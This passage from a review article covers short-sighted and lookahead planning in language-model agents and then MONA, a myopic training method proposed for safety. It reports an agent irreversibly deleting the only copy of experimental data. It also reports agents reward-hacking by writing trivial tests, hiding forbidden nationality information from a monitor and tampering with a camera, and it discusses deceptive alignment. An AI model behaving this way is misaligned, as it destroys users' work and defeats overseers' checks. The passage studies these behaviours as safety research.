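An agent can also make a fatal mistake without choosing a tempting action. In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026), an action that isn't possible in the current state ends the run. The best combination of model and prompting method solved 78% of the solvable tasks when it wrote a complete plan before acting. No agent that acted step by step solved more than 40%, although it could have written the whole plan first and then carried it out.

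The step-by-step agents changed the environment far more often than they inspected it, and most of their failed runs ended with an impossible action. This shows that they acted without checking, but an agent that misjudges the current state isn't necessarily ignoring the future. The four models tested included older ones such as Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite.

The same caution applies to *SokoBench* (Monti and colleagues, 2026), which uses simplified versions of Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes into place. Reasoning models did worse once a solution needed more than 25 moves. The researchers suggest that errors build up until the model can't recover, but they also point to trouble counting and keeping track of positions, which is a different problem from making short-sighted choices.

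In more realistic work, whether agents recover from their mistakes depends heavily on the task. Rahman and colleagues had people mark the first mistake in each run, and found that agents still solved the task in 30.5% of runs that contained one. In software engineering, the agents overlooked 76% of their first mistakes but still solved the task 72% of the time, because failing tests and error messages exposed the problem. Computer-use agents usually noticed their mistakes but solved the task only 19% of the time.

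Agents also recovered poorly in other tests. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a benchmark that puts agents into 2,250 desktop situations where something has already gone wrong. At best, they recognised the error 44% of the time. In *ReflectPO* (2026), the small model Qwen3-8B corrected all its errors in only 14% of the runs that contained any. These figures measure how well agents repair mistakes, whatever the cause, so they are not rates of myopia.

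The rate of hasty decisions varies just as much. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) reports "premature commitments", where an agent goes ahead too soon, in 19.3% of the airline runs and 0.8% of the retail runs from τ²-bench, a set of customer-service tasks.

Rahman and colleagues also found 65 unsafe actions across their runs, three quarters of them irreversible. In one run, an agent ran out of disk space while building a software project and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of an experiment that had taken weeks to compute. Deleting it solved the immediate problem but caused a much larger loss later, as a myopic trap does. The benchmark still scored the run as solved, because the lost experiment wasn't part of the task and didn't affect its reward.

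## Methods that make agents weigh later outcomes

There are two main ways to make an agent take later outcomes into account. The agent can search, which means using extra computation at every decision to examine possible futures. Alternatively, its developers can use extra computation in advance to train it on long-run results, so that the action with the highest score is more often the one with the best future.

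### Search with an exact map

Wang, Wu and colleagues designed a search method called FLARE (Future-aware LookAhead with Reward Estimation) and tested it on the same knowledge-graph questions as their other rules. FLARE is a form of *Monte Carlo tree search*, which explores a tree of possible futures one path at a time and spends more effort on branches that have gone well so far. To make one decision, FLARE works as follows:

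1. A language model proposes up to eight actions for each state that the search reaches.
2. The search runs 16 simulations, each following a path of up to three actions.
3. A language model compares the paths and gives each one a score.
4. Each action receives the average score of the simulations that passed through it.
5. The agent takes the first action with the highest average and starts a new search from the next state.

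During a simulation, FLARE follows the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c × √(log N(s) / (N(s, a) + 1)).

Here Q(s, a) is the action's average score so far, N(s, a) is the number of simulations that have taken it, N(s) is the number that have passed through the state, and c is 1.4. The second term is a bonus for actions the search has tried less often, as in the UCB method for choosing buttons. Suppose ten simulations have started with action x, with an average score of 0.6, and four with action y, with an average of 0.4. The formula gives 1.29 for x and 1.42 for y, so the next simulation tries y. The bonus affects only which futures FLARE examines, so if the averages stay the same, the agent still takes x.

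Averaging can undervalue an action that leads to another choice, as random-play values did for road F. One turn from road F gives 10 and the other gives 0, so after one simulation of each, its average is 5, below road E's 6. A second simulation of the good turn raises road F's average to about 6.7, above road E's.

Eight actions per state give 512 possible three-action paths, so 16 simulations cover at most about 3% of them. The published pseudocode also ends a simulation when it reaches a new state, which could leave many of the 16 only one or two steps deep. FLARE therefore depends heavily on good proposals from the language model.

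Averaged over four language models and two agent frameworks, the accuracies were:

| | CWQ | WebQSP | GrailQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | 59.8% | 78.2% | 76.5% |
| Two-step lookahead | 66.5% | 84.7% | 81.6% |
| FLARE | 71.8% | 89.9% | 87.8% |

Two-step lookahead provides about half of FLARE's gain. With FLARE, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model beat GPT-4o with single-step choice in five of six comparisons and was 0.1 points behind in the other. FLARE also helped larger models. On CWQ, it raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 15.4 points in one framework and 10.2 in the other, compared with 11.2 and 8.1 for the Llama model.

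These gains don't come from search alone. The single-step and lookahead rules add up scores for individual links, while FLARE uses a language model to score whole paths, which may be a better scoring method. The single-step baseline also scores lower than the frameworks' published results. Wang, Wu and colleagues list a published accuracy of 75.0% on CWQ for the Plan-on-Graph framework. In their own tests of that framework with GPT-4o, single-step choice reached 68.6% and FLARE reached 78.8%. FLARE's lead is 10.2 points over single-step choice but only 3.8 over the published result, although the earlier runs may have used a different model.

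The answer is also often only three links away, so the questions rarely test what happens when important rewards lie beyond the search window.

FLARE used about 21,000 tokens on average, presumably per question. It limits the number of proposed actions, and without that limit it needed 61,000 tokens to reach the same accuracy. It also stores the scores of up to 200 paths and reuses them for similar paths. Without this memory, it used 34,000 tokens for about the same accuracy.

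FLARE still took 17.8% of the traps at the first step. But in the failed runs the researchers read, short-sighted early choices were less common than with any other method. More of the remaining failures came from looping or stopping before reaching the answer. A better estimate of each path's value wouldn't necessarily fix these, because the agent also has to recognise where it has already been and when it has finished.

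Wang, Wu and colleagues also tested FLARE in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, such as finding an alarm clock and examining it under a desk lamp, in which some actions can make the task impossible to finish. The baseline was ReAct, a standard method in which the model repeatedly writes a short thought, acts and reads the result. On 200 tasks, GPT-4o-mini succeeded 61.3% of the time with ReAct, 77.8% with FLARE and 73.5% with a tree search that committed to its whole plan. The 4.3-point gap between FLARE and the tree search is weak evidence for replanning after every action, because chance could easily produce a gap of that size with only 200 tasks.

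### When the model has to imagine the future

An agent on a knowledge graph can look up where each link leads, but in other environments it may have to use the language model to predict what would happen. *Non-Myopic Generation of Language Models for Reasoning and Planning* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called Predictive-Decoding. Before each step, the model generates several possible continuations, for example eight of up to six steps each. In an agent task, these include the model's predictions of how the environment will respond. A program weights each continuation by the probability the model assigns it, draws one at random according to the weights, and keeps only its first step.

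With enough continuations, the chance of choosing action a is proportional to

P(a) × exp(average probability of the continuations that begin with a / τ),

where P(a) is the model's ordinary probability for the action and τ (tau) controls how much the continuations matter. In the earlier example, "Turn" was the likelier first word (0.6 against 0.4), but "Stop here" was the likeliest message (0.40 against 0.30). With τ = 0.05, the method chooses "Stop" 83% of the time. With τ = 1, it does so only 42% of the time, close to the model's ordinary behaviour.

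Mistakes are often easier to recognise a few steps later, which is one reason to look at continuations. Ma and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo rate unfinished ALFWorld runs. Its ratings had a correlation of only 0.13 with people's ratings, but this rose to 0.29 when the model was also given the next three steps. In school maths problems, Llama 3 gave the first wrong step about the same score as correct steps, and the scores differed clearly only after several more steps. Adding the next three steps wasn't enough to help there, and the correlation with people's judgements fell slightly, from 0.42 to 0.38.

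Ma and colleagues also report that about 60% of Llama 3's greedy answers to maths problems were "myopic", meaning that the model gave some other answer a noticeably higher probability. On the school problems, 76.5% of wrong answers and 57.3% of correct ones were myopic. The measure is weak evidence of whether the model ignores consequences, because greedy decoding can miss the most likely answer even when every token probability accounts for what follows, and over half of the correct answers were myopic too.

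Predictive-Decoding's ALFWorld results are stronger evidence that looking ahead helps. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters completed 18.7% of the tasks with ReAct and 19.4% when it acted without written reasoning. Adding Predictive-Decoding to the second method raised its success rate to 44.0%. In one task, the step-by-step agent picked up a phone while looking for the alarm clock, and could not pick up the clock when it got there. With foresight, the model left the phone where it was and looked on the next table. Predictive-Decoding took about 52 times as much computation as acting without reasoning and about five times as much as ReAct.

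The case for the method is less clear in mathematics. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters solved 71.3% of the school problems normally and 78.5% with Predictive-Decoding, which used over 20 times the computation. The model solved 80.9% when it wrote eight answers and the most common one was chosen, which used only eight times the computation. On a harder set of problems, Predictive-Decoding did better than choosing the most common answer, with 34.0% against 31.8%. In coding, it raised the same model's success rate on one test from 44.3% to 57.3% but lowered another model's score on a second test from 38.6% to 34.0%.

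Predictive-Decoding normally evaluates possible futures using the model's own probabilities, which measure how likely a future is, not how good it is. Ma and colleagues also tried using a separate model trained to judge mathematical reasoning. Ordinary generation solved 70.4% of the school problems, and choosing the answer the judge scored highest from several complete answers solved 85.9%. Predictive-Decoding with the same judge solved 87.9%, but used about four times as much computation as choosing among complete answers. Most of the gain therefore came from the judge, and step-by-step search added two percentage points.

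### Learning from failed attempts

A language model may predict later outcomes poorly because it doesn't know the particular environment. Song and Cai (2026), in *Agentic vs. Parametric World Models*, warn that a false belief about the current state can persist and affect one decision after another. Searching further ahead doesn't correct such a belief and may produce more predictions that depend on it.

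Holt, Luyten and colleagues (2025), in *Fact-Augmented Lookahead Planning for LLM Agents*, address this by having the agent collect facts from experience. After each attempt, a language model reads the record and writes short statements that would have helped, such as "(1,0) is a hole." A filter replays the attempt and keeps a statement only if it improves the model's predictions of what happened next. The agent then includes these facts in its prompts while it searches:

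1. The model proposes up to four actions.
2. For each action, it predicts the next observation and the immediate reward.
3. It repeats this from each predicted state, up to three steps ahead.
4. It estimates the long-run value of the states where the search stops.
5. The agent adds up the predicted rewards and discounted values, subtracts a small cost per step, and takes the best first action.

The language model's parameters never change, so all the learning is in the list of facts.

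In one run of a small grid game with hidden holes, a ReAct agent made 83 attempts without reaching the goal, often falling into the same two holes. The fact-based planner fell into a different hole on each of its first four attempts and reached the goal on the fifth. After one more fall, it took the shortest path every time.

Search without the facts didn't help. Holt and colleagues tested Tree of Thoughts at search depths from one to five. Its average score stayed between −51 and −62, about the same as ReAct's −50, while tokens per action rose almost tenfold. An agent that doesn't know where the holes are can't avoid them by searching further ahead. With the facts, ReAct scored 2 and the full planner scored 8, but each had only three runs, so the difference could be due to chance.

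On the 134 ALFWorld tasks, the agents could attempt each task repeatedly within a fixed number of steps:

| | Average return | Tasks eventually solved | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 5.00 | 100.0% | 35,530 |
| ReAct with facts | 8.53 | 98.5% | 74,419 |
| Facts and lookahead | 10.42 | 91.8% | 827,931 |

The return is the sum of the rewards from every attempt, so an agent that finishes quickly can earn more by finishing more often. Facts account for about two thirds of the gain in return. Lookahead accounts for the rest but takes 11 times as many tokens, and the agent that used it failed more tasks altogether. Plain ReAct might therefore suit a job that only needs to be done once, and the planner one that is repeated many times.

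An ALFWorld success rate means little without the test conditions. ReAct succeeded on 18.7% of tasks in Ma and colleagues' test, which allowed 20 steps, and on 61.3% in Wang, Wu and colleagues' test. When Holt and colleagues allowed repeated attempts, it eventually succeeded on every task. The three studies also used different setups, so comparisons between methods are informative mainly within each study.

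The fact-based planner needs to be able to fail without lasting harm. In the game, an agent that falls into a hole loses one point and starts again. An agent that deletes the only copy of an experiment's data can write down a useful fact afterwards, but it can't restore the data. For such actions, the agent needs a simulator, a backup, or reliable knowledge from elsewhere.

A model trained to predict the environment can also act as the simulator. In *Model-Based Imaginative Planning for Embodied Agents* (2026), a language model proposes actions, a separate world model predicts what would follow, and the language model revises its choice. The world model uses earlier interactions to improve its predictions. In a visual version of ALFWorld, this method did better than the fine-tuned agents and the other search methods in the comparison.

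### Writing the whole plan first

An agent can also write out a complete plan before acting. This differs from lookahead because the agent may write only one plan and never compare it with another. It might still choose each step short-sightedly.

*Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (Otani, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) compared planning all steps in advance with choosing them one at a time, on questions that require looking things up in databases or Wikipedia. One example is "Which company has more employees: Google or the parent company of Instagram?" The planning agent listed all its tool calls at the start and made a new plan only if a call failed. The step-by-step agent made one call, read the result and then chose the next.

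Four language models answered five sets of questions, which gave 20 comparisons. In 17 of these, the two methods' accuracies were within four percentage points of each other. The exceptions were:

| Model | Questions | Complete plan | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | GrailQA | 84.5% | 69.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | GraphQ | 74.9% | 57.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | Several Wikipedia questions at once | 51.7% | 61.5% |

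The step-by-step agents typically read two to three times as many tokens because they reprocessed the instructions and tool descriptions at every step. They had no consistent advantage on questions that needed longer chains of calls or had more separate parts. Making the tools less reliable hurt both methods about equally in most cases.

Gemini 3 Flash often got stuck when it chose one step at a time. On GrailQA, it repeated an identical call in 29.3% of questions, compared with 1.9% when it wrote complete plans. With a weaker search tool on the Wikipedia questions, the rates were 66.9% and 13.9%. Otani and colleagues suggest that having to rewrite the rest of the plan after a failure may lead the model to change its approach instead of retrying the same call. They didn't test this explanation directly, but if it is right, requiring complete plans would be an easy way to make an agent consider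 later steps.

Their results match those of Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, whose agents also did better when they wrote the whole plan first. In both cases, the agent had most of the information it needed at the start. Looking up a fact also leaves the database unchanged, so a bad lookup wastes time but rarely stops the agent from finding the right answer later. Otani and colleagues expect step-by-step choice to remain useful when an agent has to explore or conditions keep changing. In the grid with hidden holes, for instance, no agent could write a reliable plan before its first attempt.

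### Training in place of search

Reinforcement learning can train an agent to consider long-run results when choosing actions, just as it can train a model to do so when choosing the tokens of a single answer. The agent attempts many tasks and receives a reward when it completes one, so it becomes less likely to take actions that look attractive but usually lead to failure.

Wang, Wu and colleagues report ALFWorld results for an agent trained in this way, which reasons in writing before it acts. It completed 77.4% of the tasks, compared with FLARE's 77.8%, a difference of less than one task in 200. An agent without a search program therefore did about as well as the best search method, which counts against their conclusion that coherent behaviour over long horizons requires "explicit planning mechanisms beyond local reasoning". The agent's written reasoning may involve some comparison of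 futures, and they credit it with partial lookahead. The result suggests that an agent does not need a separate search procedure on these tasks, but leaves open whether it needs to look ahead at all.

The choice between training and search depends partly on which method's requirements can be met. Training needs a large number of attempts, many of which fail, and a reward that reliably identifies success. If success is very rare, the agent has almost nothing to learn from. A trained agent may also do worse in an environment that differs from the ones it practised in. Search can adapt to a new environment immediately, but only if the agent can predict and judge the results of its actions there.

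Developers can also reward a single action for its later effects. Chatbot training often rewards each reply by itself, which can favour an immediate answer over a question that would help later. If someone asks for help with a speech, a full draft may look better than "Who is the audience?", even though the question could save several rounds of corrections. *CollabLLM* (2025) introduces a *multiturn-aware reward*, which simulates how the conversation might continue after a reply and scores the reply by how well the whole conversation serves the user's goal.

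This reward estimates the long-run value of a reply, given assumptions about how the user and the model will behave afterwards. It therefore requires a realistic simulated user and a reliable way to judge a conversation. If simulated users answer every question patiently and real users don't, the reward will favour asking too many questions.

*Thinking into the Future* (Noci, Bachmann and colleagues, 2026) describes another training method, *latent lookahead*, which aims to make the model look ahead inside the network. At chosen points, the model pauses and feeds its hidden states back into itself several times. It is trained to use these extra states to predict the next several tokens of the correct answer. The states can influence one another in both directions, so a prediction about a later token can change the model's choice of the next one. The model then writes only that next token.

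They illustrate the idea with a small Sudoku. The first empty square could hold a 1 or a 3, but a later square in the same row can hold only a 3, so the first must be a 1. A model that fills in the squares from left to right has to work out the later square before it can determine the first.

Noci and colleagues trained small two-layer networks from scratch on four kinds of puzzle:

| | Ordinary training | Extra pause tokens | Latent lookahead |
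|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 Sudoku | 78.0% | 86.0% | 93.5% |
| 9×9 Sudoku | 12.5% | 12.5% | 35.5% |
| Finding a connected point on a map | 80.5% | 82.5% | 91.8% |
| Mazes | 18.5% | 19.5% | 21.5% |

The pause tokens gave the network extra computation without training it to predict future tokens. They didn't match the method, so extra computation alone doesn't explain the results. A deeper, 32-layer network with ordinary training didn't match it either, solving only 80.0% of the small Sudokus.

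However, the method gave mixed results when the researchers added it to two small pretrained language models, Olmo 2 and Qwen 2.5. On maths and logic questions, it roughly matched ordinary training, and the models seemed to have trouble learning to look ahead. The method also requires correct answers to imitate. An agent can learn to solve a Sudoku by predicting the next part of a known solution, but it can't learn this way which of two untried plans would earn more.

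### What agents can do in late 2026

Agents have become much better at long tasks. The Remote Labor Index measures how often their work on real freelance projects is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

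These scores show that language-model agents can handle more than short tasks. But they measure the finished work, and agents that choose actions in very different ways could produce the same file. One might compare many plans before each step. Another might take the action it rates highest, because training has made its ratings reflect later results. A third might make short-sighted choices, then notice and fix the problems, which is often possible when the work is a document or a computer program.

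The failures are just as hard to interpret. An agent that submits a poor animation may have ruined the project with an early choice, or it may draw poorly. Zhang's time-travel stories could separate such explanations because a program could calculate the value of every option, which nobody can do for a typical freelance project.

It is also unclear how much a separate search procedure would add to the newest agents, because the tests of FLARE and Predictive-Decoding used models from 2024 or earlier, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3. A direct test would compare a current model's performance with and without search, using the same tasks, tools and amount of computation, and check whether the difference grows when early mistakes have serious consequences and are hard to undo.

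## Short-sighted training as a safety measure

The methods in the previous section make agents take later rewards into account. Some alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, want to limit this during training because they worry that the rewards may be wrong. An agent trained on the rewards of a whole episode can learn to use its early steps to set up a large reward later, in ways its overseers would reject if they understood them.

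Suppose the courier's fork has a third road, C. It pays nothing on the first leg but leads to a depot where a flaw in the payment system lets the courier collect 20 for deliveries that never happened. Training on whole trips teaches the courier to take road C, because 20 is more than road B's 11. If training rewards each turn only for its immediate pay, the turn onto road C gets no credit for the 20, but the turn onto road B also gets no credit for the legitimate 10 that follows it.

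### Early posts on myopia

Much of the early discussion took place on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, two websites where alignment researchers publish and criticise ideas. Abram Demski's essay *Partial Agency* (2019) builds on a notion of "myopia" that Demski credits to the researcher Evan Hubinger.

Demski considers a model that learns to answer questions one at a time. Suppose it could make the second question much easier by answering the first slightly worse. Ordinary supervised learning penalises the parts of the model that caused the worse first answer and gives them no special credit for the easier second question, so training tends to remove the manipulation. Reinforcement learning credits earlier actions with later rewards, so it can strengthen the same manipulation. Demski had tended to expect attempts to build limited agents to fail, because an agent that uses every available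 route to its goal should do better. In the essay, Demski suggests instead that training may produce limited agents by default, since learning usually happens in separate episodes.

One reader objected that a model might develop a goal about the stored record of its errors and learn to alter that record. Altering it could take a single step, so a short horizon wouldn't prevent it. Another reader thought such a goal unlikely, because it requires a detailed understanding of the computer the model runs on.

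In *Open Problems with Myopia*, Mark Xu and Evan Hubinger argue that myopia should remove a model's reason to deceive. A deceptive model behaves well in training so that it can pursue other aims later. This means giving up something now for a later gain, which a model that optimizes only for the present should have no reason to do. They illustrate myopia with a button that gives the agent a reward of 1 now but reduces its reward by 10 in the next episode, which a myopic agent should press.

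They then describe ways this could fail. The agent might reason that its earlier selves think as it does. If they all press, each ends up with 1 − 10 = −9, and if they all refrain, each gets 0, so even an agent that cares only about its own episode may refrain. In another version, the button penalises only agents after the 1,000th step. An agent that doesn't know which step it is at will refrain if it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that it is past that point. An agent could also have a short-term goal unrelated to reward, such as not pressing the button.

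Conversely, Carlsmith argues in the report *Scheming AIs* that training models to pursue long-term goals makes the motives for such deception more likely. These arguments are all conceptual and include no measurements of how often training has either effect.

### How MONA works

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) turned the idea into a training method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), and tested it at Google DeepMind. The agent's reward for each step is the step's immediate reward plus an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be later. Training never credits later rewards to earlier steps.

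In state s, ordinary reinforcement learning trains the agent towards the action a with the highest

r(s, a) + γV(T(s, a)),

where V is the discounted sum of the rewards that the agent goes on to earn from the next state. MONA trains it towards the action with the highest

r(s, a) + A(s, a),

where A is the overseer's approval. To apply the method, developers can cut each episode into single steps, add the approval to each step's reward, and run a standard learning algorithm on the pieces.

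Both objectives favour the action with the highest number, but they get their information about the future from different places. V comes from what happened when the agent tried things. A comes from the overseer's opinion, formed without seeing the results. Suppose the courier's overseer knows about the deliveries on road B and sees no use for road C:

| First turn | Reward now | Later rewards | Score in ordinary training | Overseer's forecast | Score in MONA |
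|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| B | 1 | 10 | 11 | 10 | 11 |
| C | 0 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

Ordinary training leads to road C, and MONA leads to road B. With MONA, the overseer didn't need to know about the flaw in the payment system or recognise the cheating. This is MONA's main attraction, because the usual remedy is to correct the reward, which people can do only after they notice the bad behaviour.

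Taking road C is an example of *reward hacking*, which means earning a high reward in a way the designer wouldn't want. It is a multi-step hack because the courier needs both the turn and the false claim to collect the 20. MONA targets only multi-step hacks. If the courier were already at the depot, the false claim would earn the 20 immediately, and MONA would reinforce it unless the overseer's disapproval outweighed that reward.

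### The experiments

In the first two experiments, agents based on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash took two steps per task. Ordinary training and MONA used the same feedback and differed only in whether the reward for the second step also counted towards the first.

In the coding task, the agent wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A language model rated the tests for correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The agent earned a reward for the share of its tests that its code passed. Farquhar and colleagues used 649 problems for training and kept 500 for evaluation. They told the agent to act as a bad programmer, because the model was already too good at such problems for training to improve it much.

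With ordinary training, the agent learned to write tests so easy that wrong code could pass them. Its measured reward was higher than the MONA agent's, but its code did worse on separate, high-quality tests. The researchers ran each method ten times.

The second task used invented loan applications. The agent summarised an application, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. The applicant's nationality predicted the right answer every time, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. The agent earned 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary.

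The agent with ordinary training scored well above 0.4 and almost never triggered the monitor. When the researchers changed only the nationality on each application, the agent's performance fell sharply, so its summaries must have carried the nationality in a disguised form. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and the change made no difference to it. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the agent with ordinary training still disguised the information, so the penalty hadn't taught it to do this. Farquhar and colleagues suspect that the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality.

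The third task had longer episodes, of up to 50 steps, on a grid of 16 squares. The agent earned a reward of 1 for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in. The agent could collect a second reward by interfering with the camera. The overseer's approval came from a policy that did the task as intended. An agent trained on one step at a time didn't learn to interfere with the camera, but agents trained over long horizons did.

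The researchers repeated this test with a neural network. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, gives the final rates from their published data:

| | Cheated | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA | 0.0% | 99.9% |

MONA also removed cheating from a network that initially cheated every time. MONA therefore changes which behaviour training reinforces, rather than only keeping the agent from discovering the trick.

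Farquhar and colleagues built these tasks so that cheating would appear. The results show that MONA can prevent cheating, but not how often ordinary training produces it in practice. In another task, they expected agents with ordinary training to learn to collude across a series of auctions. The agents tried colluding but didn't keep it up, so the comparison with MONA was inconclusive.

### Approval as an estimate of Q*

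If the overseer's forecast equals V* of the next state, MONA's score is Q*, and taking the action with the highest score is optimal. Farquhar and colleagues prove this. They also prove that if the forecast is instead what some expert would earn from the next state, the trained agent earns at least as much as that expert. MONA can therefore improve on imitating the expert.

The earlier bound of 2eH applies when forecasts have errors. If an episode has 20 decisions, every score is within 1 of Q*, and the agent learns to take the highest-scoring action each time, it loses at most 2 × 1 × 20 = 40. This is an inference from the bound, which Farquhar and colleagues don't apply to approval. If each reward lies between 0 and 1, no episode is worth more than 20, so the bound is informative only when the errors are below 0.5. With errors of at most 0.1, the loss is at most 4.

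The agent's loss therefore depends on how well the overseer foresees consequences. If the overseer had forecast only 3 for road B, that road would have scored 4, and the courier would have taken road A for 5.

For safety, though, Q* must measure an action's value by the rewards people intend, which may differ from the recorded ones. An overseer who predicted the recorded payments perfectly would forecast 20 for road C, and MONA would then teach the courier to cheat. The proof of optimality concerns recorded rewards, so it does not guarantee safety when those are flawed. In the loan task, the MONA agent gave up as much as 0.6 in recorded reward per application, which it could have earned only by using nationality.

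In a variant of the loan experiment, the researchers replaced the overseer's opinion with the reward that a fixed copy of the model earned when it made the decision from the agent's summary. This tied approval to a real outcome, and the agent again learned to cheat, writing summaries that swayed the copy according to the applicant's nationality.

Farquhar and colleagues conclude that approval must depend on whether an action seems good to the overseer, not on what it actually leads to. In the strictest version, the overseer approves an action only if it would help them finish the task themselves. In a looser version, used in the main experiments, the overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on. Delegating this forecast to a prediction market might reveal more good strategies, but traders could also bet on a trick the overseer would have rejected. If the overseer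 waits for the real outcome and passes the reward back, MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

The short horizon doesn't provide the protection by itself. Any fixed set of MONA scores is the optimal action-value function (Q*) of some reward, so ordinary training on that reward over the full horizon would have the same best policy as MONA. If approval is converted into such a reward, the protection comes from people's forecasts, whichever method uses them. The horizon mattered in the experiments because both methods received the same feedback.

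### When the overseer is a model

People can't rate every step of a long training run, so developers would probably train a model to predict approval. Heath tried this on the camera task with two simple models. One predicted the probability that the agent would do the task as intended, and the other predicted the probability that it would cheat. Heath used the difference between the two probabilities as the approval score.

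In the best run, the agent never cheated but did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and tested most settings only once. An agent that fails at nearly everything has little chance to cheat, as Heath points out, so the absence of cheating is weak evidence of safety. One of the two models also had to learn what cheating looks like, which MONA is supposed to make unnecessary.

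A compromise is to credit each action with the rewards of the next few steps and use approval only for what comes after. This has the same form as k-step lookahead with an estimate at the end. When Farquhar and colleagues added random errors to the approval in the camera task, the agent needed a longer horizon to do well, but a longer horizon also made cheating more likely. Even with large errors, some horizon gave good results without cheating, but the researchers could identify it only because they knew what the cheating was. Developers who don't know that would have to guess, and Farquhar and colleagues advise them to err toward a shorter horizon.

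### Costs and gaps

MONA gives up good strategies that people can't foresee along with the bad ones. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts first thought was a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer would probably have disapproved of it. An agent trained with MONA can still surpass its overseer in other ways, because judging a proposal is often easier than thinking of it, and the agent can explain why an unfamiliar action should work.

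Short-sighted training also creates a competitive problem. A company that trains on outcomes will usually get a higher measured reward, and it doesn't need a forecast at every step. Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose reward hacking they considered detectable and fixable. A reader commenting on the accompanying blog post by Farquhar, Lindner and Shah, also titled *MONA*, asked why companies hadn't adopted the method if it worked so well. Shah replied that it often lowers measured reward and that there was little serious reward hacking to prevent at the time.

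This argument against MONA weakens when the measured reward is a poor guide to quality. In the coding task, the agent that looked worse was the better programmer. A company with a good independent test could have discovered this, but without one it would have picked the wrong agent. The loan task shows the risk of relying on a monitor instead, since the monitor's penalties stayed close to zero while the agent used the forbidden information.

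MONA doesn't stop an agent from deceiving its overseer within a single step, for example by flattering a user. In the coding task, some agents wrote code that recognised the listed tests instead of solving the problem, and only a penalty for long programs removed the incentive to do this. Developers therefore have to choose steps small enough that one bad step can't do unacceptable harm, but nobody knows how small that is for a very capable agent.

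However, approval can discourage some harmful single steps that an outcome reward doesn't penalise. The agent that deleted weeks of experimental data to free disk space still passed its benchmark. An overseer who had to approve the deletion could have rated it badly, but only if they recognised what the directory contained. MONA also doesn't help if every step towards a disaster looks like the best one available.

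### Short-sighted training and short-sighted choice

Short-sighted training can still produce an agent that acts for the long run. If the overseer judges actions well, the courier takes road B, giving up 4 on the first leg in return for later payments. A model may even have to learn to work out long-run consequences itself in order to predict which action the overseer will approve. Conversely, an agent trained on whole episodes may do no planning when it acts.

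The agent may also learn long-term goals that differ from its reward. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah acknowledge that it might then choose a step that commits it to pursuing those goals later. They trace this concern largely to discussions such as Richard Ngo's 2020 essay *Arguments Against Myopic Training*. MONA doesn't reward the agent for doing this, but it doesn't rule it out.

Developers could also undo the protection by adding a search procedure after training. A search that adds up recorded payments over the next two legs would find the 20 on road C, even though training never reinforced the turn that leads there. To keep the protection, developers would have to make the search score plans by the overseer's forecasts as well.
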